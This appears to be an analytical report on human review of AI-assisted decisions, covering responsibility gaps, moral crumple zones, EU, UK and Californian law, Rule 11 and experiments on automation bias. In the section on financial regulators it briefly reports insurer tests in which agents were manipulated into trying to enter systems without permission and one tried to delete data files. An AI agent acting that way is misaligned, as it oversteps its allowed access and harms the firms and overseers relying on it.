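In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users can predict or control, so when it causes harm, there may be nobody who meets the usual conditions for responsibility. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for cases where an opaque system and a complicated organisation make it hard to see who is responsible.

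Having nobody to blame is different from having trouble finding the person to blame. The office with five-minute reviews has no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the manager chose the target. A signature can close a real gap only if the signer has control and knowledge, and it can make the manager's responsibility harder to see by giving investigators a more obvious person to blame.

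*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, proposes two conditions that designers could meet to prevent such gaps. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Drafting software would fail this condition if it ignored a man's complaint to his manager when such complaints matter under the benefits rules.

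The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who has a proper technical and moral understanding of the system. This condition concerns how an organisation sets up a system, whereas tracing in the debate about ignorance concerns one person's earlier choices.

The person who understands the system does not have to be the signer. A specialist who had designed the drafting rules, tested them and studied their mistakes might satisfy the condition even if the officer knew nothing about the software. The office would then have meaningful human control, but the officer's signature would not provide it. If nobody at the office or the vendor understood the system, the condition would not be met, however many people signed.

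### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in highly automated systems and found that blame often fell on a person who had little control over what the system did. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

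Chiodo and colleagues apply the idea to a crash in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it had no category for someone crossing the road outside a marked crossing and misclassified the pedestrian for the next 4.1 seconds. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the driver faced criminal and civil liability, while the company escaped it.

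The driver was more than a scapegoat, having looked down for the last six seconds and allegedly watched a phone. A critic of Elish might therefore say that the law blamed the right person. But even if the driver was to blame for looking away, Uber could also be to blame for a system that relied on someone staying alert through long stretches with nothing to do.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that oversight rules can encourage this kind of misplaced blame. He reviewed 41 policy documents and found that they relied on people to correct algorithms, although most of the evidence suggested that people do this badly. He concludes that such rules make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt, then shift the blame for their mistakes from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.

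One of his examples resembles the benefits office. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support to give job seekers. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics raised concerns, it described the result as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. An agency that argues this way can credit the algorithm for successes and blame employees for failures.

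In another case, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

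Green's remedy for an algorithm that needs frequent correction is to improve it or stop using it. This may be too strict for a tool that makes some mistakes but does better with a reviewer than the process it replaced. He himself mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of its errors. His point about blame is harder to answer, because even excellent reviewers could distract attention from a manager's decision to buy a bad tool.

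### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the conditions of responsibility to test oversight. It defines an overseer as effective if and only if the person meets four conditions, which an office can easily undermine.

| Condition | What the officer needs | How her office could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
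| Causal power | A way to change the outcome | It sends the letter even if she rejects it |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the case, the software and her options | It shows her only the software's summary |
| Self-control | The ability to pay attention and act on her decision | It gives her hundreds of similar drafts a day |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to prevent harm | It rewards her only for speed |

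The first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". On the last condition, fitting intentions, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

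None of the four conditions requires the overseer to explain herself later, so the careful officer who forgot the case still meets them. Like Baum and Laux, Sterz and colleagues start from the aim of reducing risk, and they acknowledge that someone who started from another aim, such as accountability, might define effectiveness differently.

Their conditions are also easier to apply after a failure than before one. An overseer needs only enough knowledge to achieve her aims, and how much is enough depends on the setting. An office could therefore claim that its officers know enough until a serious mistake proves otherwise. It would need to test them on drafts with known errors to find out sooner.

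Sterz and colleagues expect that overseers will often be more attentive if they have to explain themselves, but they also see a danger. If officers must write a report whenever they override the software, and fear they have no good explanation, they may approve a draft they suspect is wrong. An office could avoid favouring approval by asking for reasons for both approvals and overrides.

### A formal model of human involvement

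The arrangement between person and machine also affects how easily anyone can assign responsibility afterwards. Chiodo and colleagues describe the possible arrangements using a tool from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which is a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the reply. In their model, the outside source is a person.

What matters is whether the person's reply can affect the result. A question counts as a "real query" if different replies lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the option of stopping the program does not count. This gives three main arrangements, which they illustrate with software that plans a driver's route:

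| Arrangement | Real queries | Route-planning example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The driver chooses from several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The driver and the software work out the destination, stops and type of route together |

An officer who can only approve or reject a letter is doing trivial monitoring, however important her veto may be. If she can choose between a refusal and an award, she is closer to endpoint action. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since software might collect many answers from her and use none of them.

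Chiodo and colleagues recommend more involved arrangements because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But they claim a trade-off is unavoidable, since the more steps people and machines contribute, the easier it is to explain the outcome and the harder it is to assign responsibility for it.

Suppose a man can receive benefits only if his unpaid shifts were a serious problem and he complained before he resigned. An officer judges the first point and software checks the second. The officer wrongly decides that the problem was minor, and the software misreads the date of his complaint. The log records both mistakes, so the office can fully explain the refusal, but correcting either one alone would still have left the man without benefits. If the software had judged both points and the officer had merely approved the letter, she would be the obvious person to hold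 responsible, but the office would know much less about what went wrong.

The case also suggests that the trade-off is weaker than Chiodo and colleagues claim. The office cannot assign the refusal to a single cause, but it can still hold the officer responsible for her own mistake and the vendor responsible for the software's mistake. In the simpler arrangement, the office knows who approved the letter, but that person may have lacked the knowledge that responsibility requires. The argument for the trade-off is also informal, because the mathematical model defines queries and outputs but does not measure responsibility or explanation.

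Courts can also divide liability when they cannot identify one cause. Chiodo and colleagues discuss British cases in which workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease, so the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that these cases could inspire a similar approach to harm from complicated work that people and AI do together.

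### Certifying accounts that one could not rebuild

The strongest case against demanding reconstruction comes from business. The chief executive of a large company signs accounts that summarise millions of transactions, and could not rebuild them alone, even from the records. Yet in the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports. They can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying a false one. If society accepts their signatures, it seems unreasonable to reject an officer's because she cannot retrace the reasoning behind a single letter.

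Liability can also make organisations careful even if nobody understands how a model works. Suppose an office issues 10,000 refusals a year, 5 per cent of them are wrong, and it must pay $2,000 for each wrong one. Its mistakes cost it $1 million a year. A $200,000 check that halved the errors would save $500,000 in payments, so the office has a reason to introduce it. It only needs to know which checks reduce mistakes, not why the software makes them. Patients might reasonably care more that a hospital makes few errors and pays for them than that it can explain them well.

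This argument works only if the errors are discovered. If only one in ten wrongly refused people appeals, the office's mistakes cost it $100,000 and the check would save it $50,000, which is less than the check costs. People who receive no clear reasons are less likely to realise they have a good case for appeal, so outcome liability still depends partly on somebody being able to explain decisions.

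The executive's signature depends on a great deal of work by other people. The same Act also requires executives to certify that they have evaluated the company's internal controls, such as procedures that prevent one employee from both ordering goods and approving the payment. AI sign-off could have similar support, but an office that only adds a signature does not have it.

| What supports the executive's signature | Possible equivalent for AI drafts | Where the comparison is weak |
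|---|---|---|
| Invoices and ledgers from which accountants can rebuild a figure | Saved files, prompts, drafts and edits | They may not contain the model's actual reasons |
| Internal controls that divide up the work | Separate people to run the software, test it and decide appeals | One officer often both uses the software and checks it |
| Outside auditors who examine samples | Independent reviewers who decide sample cases without seeing the drafts | The vendor or the office may do its own testing |
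| Accounting standards | Benefits law and agreed ways to judge a ruling | Experts may disagree about the right answer |
| Power to order corrections | Authority to change or withdraw the software | The officer rarely has it |

These supports can fail in business too. Enron's auditor approved its misleading accounts before the company collapsed in 2001, and the scandal helped produce the Act. But when the supports work, a signature can be worth something even if the executive could not redo the work, because other people can rebuild the figures and the executive has the authority to make them do it.

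As the last row of the table shows, the officer's closest counterpart in a company is the employee who approves an individual payment, not the chief executive. The company expects that employee to have looked at the invoice. The head of the benefits agency is more like the chief executive. Without reading any particular letter, she could certify that the software had passed independent tests, that staff had enough time to check its drafts and that people could appeal.

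If the agency relied on that certificate, it could let officers sign a more limited statement. An officer who had checked only that the letter had the right name and came from the approved software could say so. The man would then know that nobody had weighed his evidence, and could ask for someone to do it.

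## What the law requires of human review

European data protection law often gives a man the right to have a person review his case if nobody weighed his evidence. Laws differ in what they require of the reviewer. Some set a standard for the review itself, such as whether the reviewer could have changed the result. Others set a standard for the explanation the man receives afterwards. An officer who checked the file and then forgot it would meet the first standard but not the second, while the results might be reversed for a colleague who skimmed the letter but argues well.

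### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a social benefit. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the restriction to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone.

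Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2017, an office cannot avoid the limits in Article 22 simply by having someone sign every letter. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who skimmed the letter fails this test, even if she defends the refusal well a year later.

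An officer who checked the file meets the legal requirement, even if she has since forgotten everything. The benefits office may still be in difficulty, because the GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply. A lack of evidence that she reviewed the file would count against the office, unlike in the Weber case, where missing records helped the trustee.

The Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score estimating how likely an applicant was to repay, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and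 the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The ruling makes it harder to rely on a person at the end of the process, because what matters is how much that person depends on the machine. It does not settle whether the same applies when an office drafts a letter with its own software. A referee who carefully checks every draft and agrees with nearly all of them may still appear to draw strongly on the software.

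The largest recent penalty under Article 22 concerned decisions made without a human reviewer. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection regulators, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022.

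The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the driver deactivations first (Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026)). Uber has appealed. Even if the fine stands, it will not show how thorough a review has to be, because the authority found that the decisions were fully automated.

### The explanation that the GDPR requires

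People subject to a solely automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be.

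A company that wants to withhold the information as a trade secret must submit it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

The words "actually applied" call for a reconstruction. A credit agency can usually provide one if it has kept its formula and the customer's data. This would be much harder for an office that uses a language model, because the model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. With good enough records, the office could still test how different facts would have changed the recommendation.

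The GDPR guarantees people an explanation of a decision only when the decision was solely automated. If an officer really reviewed the file, the person affected loses this right, although national administrative law may still entitle them to reasons. An organisation can avoid a difficult explanation by showing that a person made the decision, which gives it a motive to exaggerate how much its reviewers do.

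### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how people use them. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

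An organisation cannot avoid these duties by adding a reviewer. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission took the view that human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk. The AI Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. A benefits office that puts a careful officer in charge of every refusal may therefore fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR but still have to follow the AI Act.

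Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

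Like the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, these provisions ensure that the officer could have caught the wrong date but do not establish that she looked. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for the police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

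The rules on records are also stricter for remote identification systems. Article 12 requires every high-risk system to log events automatically, but only the logs for remote identification must record who verified the results. A benefits office could therefore keep a full technical log with no record of the officer's review. Article 26 requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months. Unless another law requires longer, the office could lawfully have deleted the log by the time a tribunal asked about the refusal a year later.

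Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the right in the GDPR, this one also covers decisions that a person reviewed, which makes it more useful to the man whose benefits the officer refused. But the article does not require the officer to give the explanation herself. A colleague could read the file, set out the main grounds for refusal and describe what the software does. The man would learn why the office now thinks the refusal was right, but he might never learn whether the officer had considered those grounds when she signed.

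### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

UK legislation now distinguishes between a real and a token reviewer. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR has treated a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, but tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

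*Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires organisations to tell people when they have been subject to an automated decision and to let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The government can issue regulations that define which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) sets parallel rules for the police and other law-enforcement bodies, but lets them withhold the safeguards, including the information about the decision, when this is necessary to avoid obstructing an investigation or for certain other reasons. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. The review thus takes the place of an explanation, and its quality matters more because the person affected may be unable to challenge it.

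The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains how it judges a reviewer in *Meaningful human involvement*. The reviewer must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Applying the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate does not count as meaningful involvement.

The ICO applied this test to employers that used automated tools to sort job applications. Most believed the tools only supported their hiring managers, who looked at the scores and chose candidates themselves. But the evidence suggested the tools were often making the decisions, because managers concentrated on the highest scores and were unlikely to look properly at anyone lower down.

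In the ICO's example, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a person signed off on them. A successful candidate in the same round may have had a thorough human review. If 100 people apply and 60 are rated red, the manager could study the other 40 carefully and still leave most of the decisions to the software.

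Average review time can hide this problem. An employer might find the average reassuring because its managers' long reviews of strong candidates offset their glances at weak ones. Similarly, a benefits officer might scrutinise every award, because awards cost money, but sign refusals without reading them.

The ICO also does not count the work of people who design and configure such tools as human involvement in a particular decision, because they finish it long before anyone applies. This weakens the defence that Cigna's doctors could have examined the matching rule instead of each claim. But very simple software that merely applies a rule set by a person, such as accepting only certain types of payment card, falls outside the provisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A rule that matched diagnoses with treatments would be harder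 to classify, since someone has to judge whether a treatment suits the patient.

The ICO opened a consultation on its more detailed guidance on 31 March 2026 (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so organisations have only the regulator's draft guidance on the new law.

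The law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises the draft as requiring a reviewer with real authority who understands the basis of the automated output and can challenge or override it. The officer could meet this requirement by reading the file if "basis" means the statements and the rule that the output relied on, but nobody could meet it if "basis" means the computation inside a language model.

The British test concerns the moment of decision, so it does not require the officer to remember her reasons. Evidence still matters, because one of the ICO's criticisms was that employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers from relying too heavily on the scores. The ICO lets employers either give every candidate a meaningful review or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. An office that lets its officers sign only a limited statement, for example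 that the letter has the right name on it, would be openly choosing the second option.

### California's three requirements

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions on matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply only to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office.

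A business falls under the rules if its technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The rules then define human involvement by three requirements:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output and any other information that is relevant to making or changing the decision.
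- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second requirement is the most useful, because it covers what the reviewer does as well as what she is able to do. A bank employee with training and full authority would fail it if she read only the software's summary of a loan application when the applicant's bank statements were also relevant. The ICO's hiring manager, who barely looked at the red candidates' answers, would fail it too.

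People subject to a covered decision can ask about the technology's logic and how the business used its output. They can also opt out in some circumstances. They lose these rights if a reviewer meets the three requirements, so California's rules share the GDPR's weakness. An applicant whose case is reviewed carefully may be entitled to less information than one whose case is not. The definition also does not require the reviewer to write down her analysis.

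### The lawyer's signature

American lawyers have long had to sign documents that other people drafted. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer's signature on every written motion, and bankruptcy courts have a nearly identical rule. A lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence. The judge can penalise a lawyer who breaks the rule.

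In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the signing lawyer could not leave this inquiry to a trusted subordinate or partner. By signing, the lawyer represented that they had applied their own judgement. A later revision of the rule made law firms share the responsibility in most cases, but the signature remained more than a formality.

Another Supreme Court case shows how courts decide what a reasonable inquiry would have been. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the publisher of a trade directory had accused a competitor of copying ten entries that contained deliberate mistakes. The judge's clerk spent an hour telephoning the companies concerned and found that nine of the ten entries contained no mistakes. The courts did not need to reconstruct what the publisher had been thinking when it signed the court papers, because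 the publisher had not made the calls, and an hour of them would have exposed the error.

Whoever signs a court filing has a duty to check it first, whatever tool produced the citations. In 2026, lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious American law firm, filed court papers with AI-generated citations to cases that did not exist. Checking that a case exists takes a few minutes and does not require understanding why a model would invent one.

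The filing shows that a signature does not guarantee that anyone has checked, even when it is backed by a clear duty and the threat of a penalty. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on Futurium, a European Commission forum, goes further. It treats the filing as conclusive proof that no review process can catch AI errors, because lawyers at such a firm missed the false citations. One failure cannot establish this, since nobody knows how many invented cases lawyers find and remove before filing.

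Rule 11 is a good model for sign-offs because it makes the signer responsible for a check she can carry out. The committee that drafted its 1983 version told judges to avoid hindsight and ask what was reasonable to believe when the lawyer submitted the document. California's SB 524 similarly makes police officers verify the facts in AI-drafted reports.

However, the model depends on someone finding the errors. A lawyer's opponent has good reason to check the citations, and usually has a lawyer to do it. A man who is refused benefits may have no lawyer, and may not know that the rule cited in his refusal letter does not apply to him. Without an opponent to look for errors, the benefits office would have to check samples of its officers' work itself.

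### Review, explanation or both

The table shows whether each rule tests the review when it happens or the explanation afterwards.

| Rule | The review when it happens | The explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and the right to information | Yes, it must be more than a token gesture | Only if the decision was solely automated |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Partly, by testing what the reviewer is able to do | No |
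| AI Act, Article 12 | No, except that some logs must name the reviewers | No, but the logs may help |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, even if a person reviewed the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, it must be meaningful | Only if nobody was meaningfully involved |
| UK rules for law enforcement | Yes, including when someone reconsiders a decision | Sometimes, but a later review can replace it |
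| California's rules | Yes, with three requirements | Only if no reviewer met the requirements |
| Federal Rule 11 | Yes, the inquiry must be reasonable | Only if the judge demands an account |

None of these rules requires the officer to be able to give her original reasons a year later. If she checked the file and then forgot it, she could still pass every test of the review that applied to her, provided her office had some evidence of what she did. Her colleague who skimmed the file would fail those tests but could still write a good explanation under Article 86. The AI Act is the only law in the table that gives people a general right to an explanation even when someone has properly reviewed the decision.

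American administrative law comes closer to requiring that the reasoning can be reconstructed, as the DACA case showed, but it looks at the agency's reasons rather than the individual officer's. If a refusal letter states those reasons, a court may never ask whether the officer who signed it had thought of them herself.

### Financial regulators' doubts about human review

Banks and insurers use AI at a scale that makes it difficult to review individual outputs, and some of their regulators have begun to question such review. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered it an inadequate control. The officials thought it more important for people to remain accountable for the process as a whole.

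Industry has similar doubts. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June meeting at which members, mostly from banks and technology companies, said that firms rely widely on a human in the loop but that this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more use of exercises that simulate how a system might fail. These views are not the Bank's policy, and the members have an interest in the matter because their firms pay for reviewers.

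The FSB's draft guidance of June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, still lists individual review as one of several forms of oversight. Others include intervening only when a system reports low confidence, setting limits on what it may do and being able to shut it down. The guidance also recommends that the people who monitor a system not be the ones who designed it. Even when machines do most of the monitoring, institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability".

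To address rubber-stamping, the draft also suggests investigating cases in which people always approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. A bank could do this by inserting some recommendations it knows to be wrong.

The FSB's final version, published in October, asks for more human oversight than the draft did. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), it calls for closer supervision of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents do not reason like people. One of its case studies supports this caution. A large life insurer's tests found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data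 files (DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026)).

Approval triggers could make reviews rare enough for staff to do them carefully. The June draft gives the example of requiring human approval for transactions above a certain value. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and 50 exceed the limit, staff can examine those 50 properly. Nobody would check the other 9,950 beforehand, so the bank would have to find errors in them by other means, such as sampling. The FSB's practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks.

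An organisation that takes responsibility for its whole decision process must still review individual decisions where data protection law requires it. A British bank might appoint a senior manager to answer for its lending software, test the software every month and compensate customers for its mistakes. Under the ICO's approach, its loan refusals would still be solely automated if nobody had meaningfully considered the individual applications. In most cases the bank could keep automating refusals, but it would have to tell applicants about the decision, let them respond and have someone available who could change it.

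## Oversight designs and the evidence for them

A law can require someone to review each refusal, but the office still has to arrange the work so that the reviewer notices mistakes. Some arrangements try to make the benefits officer think for herself before she signs, which should also help her answer for the decision later. Others, such as limits on what the software can do, protect people even if she understands nothing about the draft.

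### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see a machine's answer first tend to stay close to it, so an obvious remedy is to make them decide first. The officer would read the two statements and record "award" or "refuse" before opening the draft. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts quick, automatic acceptance. Checklists in medicine and aviation have the same purpose.

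Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such devices on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time, suggested replacements and gave its reasons. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first and could then change their answer, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

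When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time. The forcing designs raised this to 27 per cent, but people without AI managed 49 per cent. Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference (57 per cent against 56), presumably because people who were slower to accept bad suggestions also rejected some good ones. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is weak evidence for judging first in particular.

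Participants found the forcing designs more complicated, and people who liked a system tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a study of 204 people that turned an AI's written reasons into diagrams. In verbal puzzles, the diagrams helped people judge when to trust the AI but were tiring to use. In visual puzzles, people enjoyed them but judged worse.

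Other tests of forcing have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes experiments in which people judged defendants' guilt and received wrong advice from an AI system. The advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards.

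### The heart-sound trial

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested judging first on people with medical training. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what appeared to be an AI system. The paper describes all 48 as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

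The researchers told participants that the AI had been right 96 per cent of the time in testing, but they had scripted its advice to get worse in steps. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another sign that something had gone wrong.

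Half the participants saw the AI's advice before hearing each recording. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81 per cent in the first ten recordings to 58 per cent in the last ten, and judging first did not prevent the fall. In the last ten, people who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so the trial is stronger evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

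Participants who judged each recording before seeing the AI's advice gave first answers that were about as accurate at the end of the trial as at the beginning, so they must have lost accuracy by changing right answers to match the AI. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, and there were only two possible answers, so it disagreed with participants exactly when they were right, and each time they switched to the AI's answer they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

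Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the AI, since their confidence in their own answers fell before their trust in the AI did. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes.

A real system would rarely go from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a doctor would normally know more about the patient. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, still doubts that a credit officer or junior lawyer who approves 50 outputs a day would do better than these participants. That is plausible for someone who skims, but a benefits officer who disagrees with the resignation date in a draft can check it in the file, whereas the participants could only play the same recording again.

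Judging first has another use, even if it does not make individual reviewers more accurate. Suppose that doctors working alone are right 80 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The doctor and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, they will disagree in about a quarter of cases:

(0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 26%

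If the AI is always wrong, it will disagree with the doctor whenever the doctor is right, which is 80 per cent of the time. A hospital that saved the doctors' first answers would therefore see disagreements triple, even if each doctor blamed herself for them. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers may be better able than individual doctors to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases.

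The officer's first answer would give a tribunal a record of what she thought before the software could influence her. It would not include her reasons unless she wrote them down. She would also have to read every file as if there were no draft, which uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the practice might help people keep their skills.

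### Expecting to be questioned

An officer who expects questions about a refusal may check it more carefully. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when having to answer for a judgement reduces people's biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps if people know before they decide that they will answer to someone they respect whose views they do not know. They must also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

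Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, explain why these conditions matter. People who know what their audience wants can simply agree with it, but those who do not know must prepare for objections, which makes them more critical of their own thinking. Once people have committed to a position, they put most of their effort into defending it. An officer who first learns at a tribunal that someone wants her reasons has already committed to her decision, so the questions come too late to improve her check.

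Expecting questions might also help her remember the case. In a 1983 experiment on legal decisions, Tetlock found that people who expected to justify their judgement remembered more of the evidence and did not give extra weight to whatever they read first.

The evidence about automated aids is less consistent. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people relied less on such an aid if they had to account for their accuracy. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in simulated flights for *Automation bias*, holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A benefits officer knows that claimants can appeal, so reminding her that she is accountable might add little.

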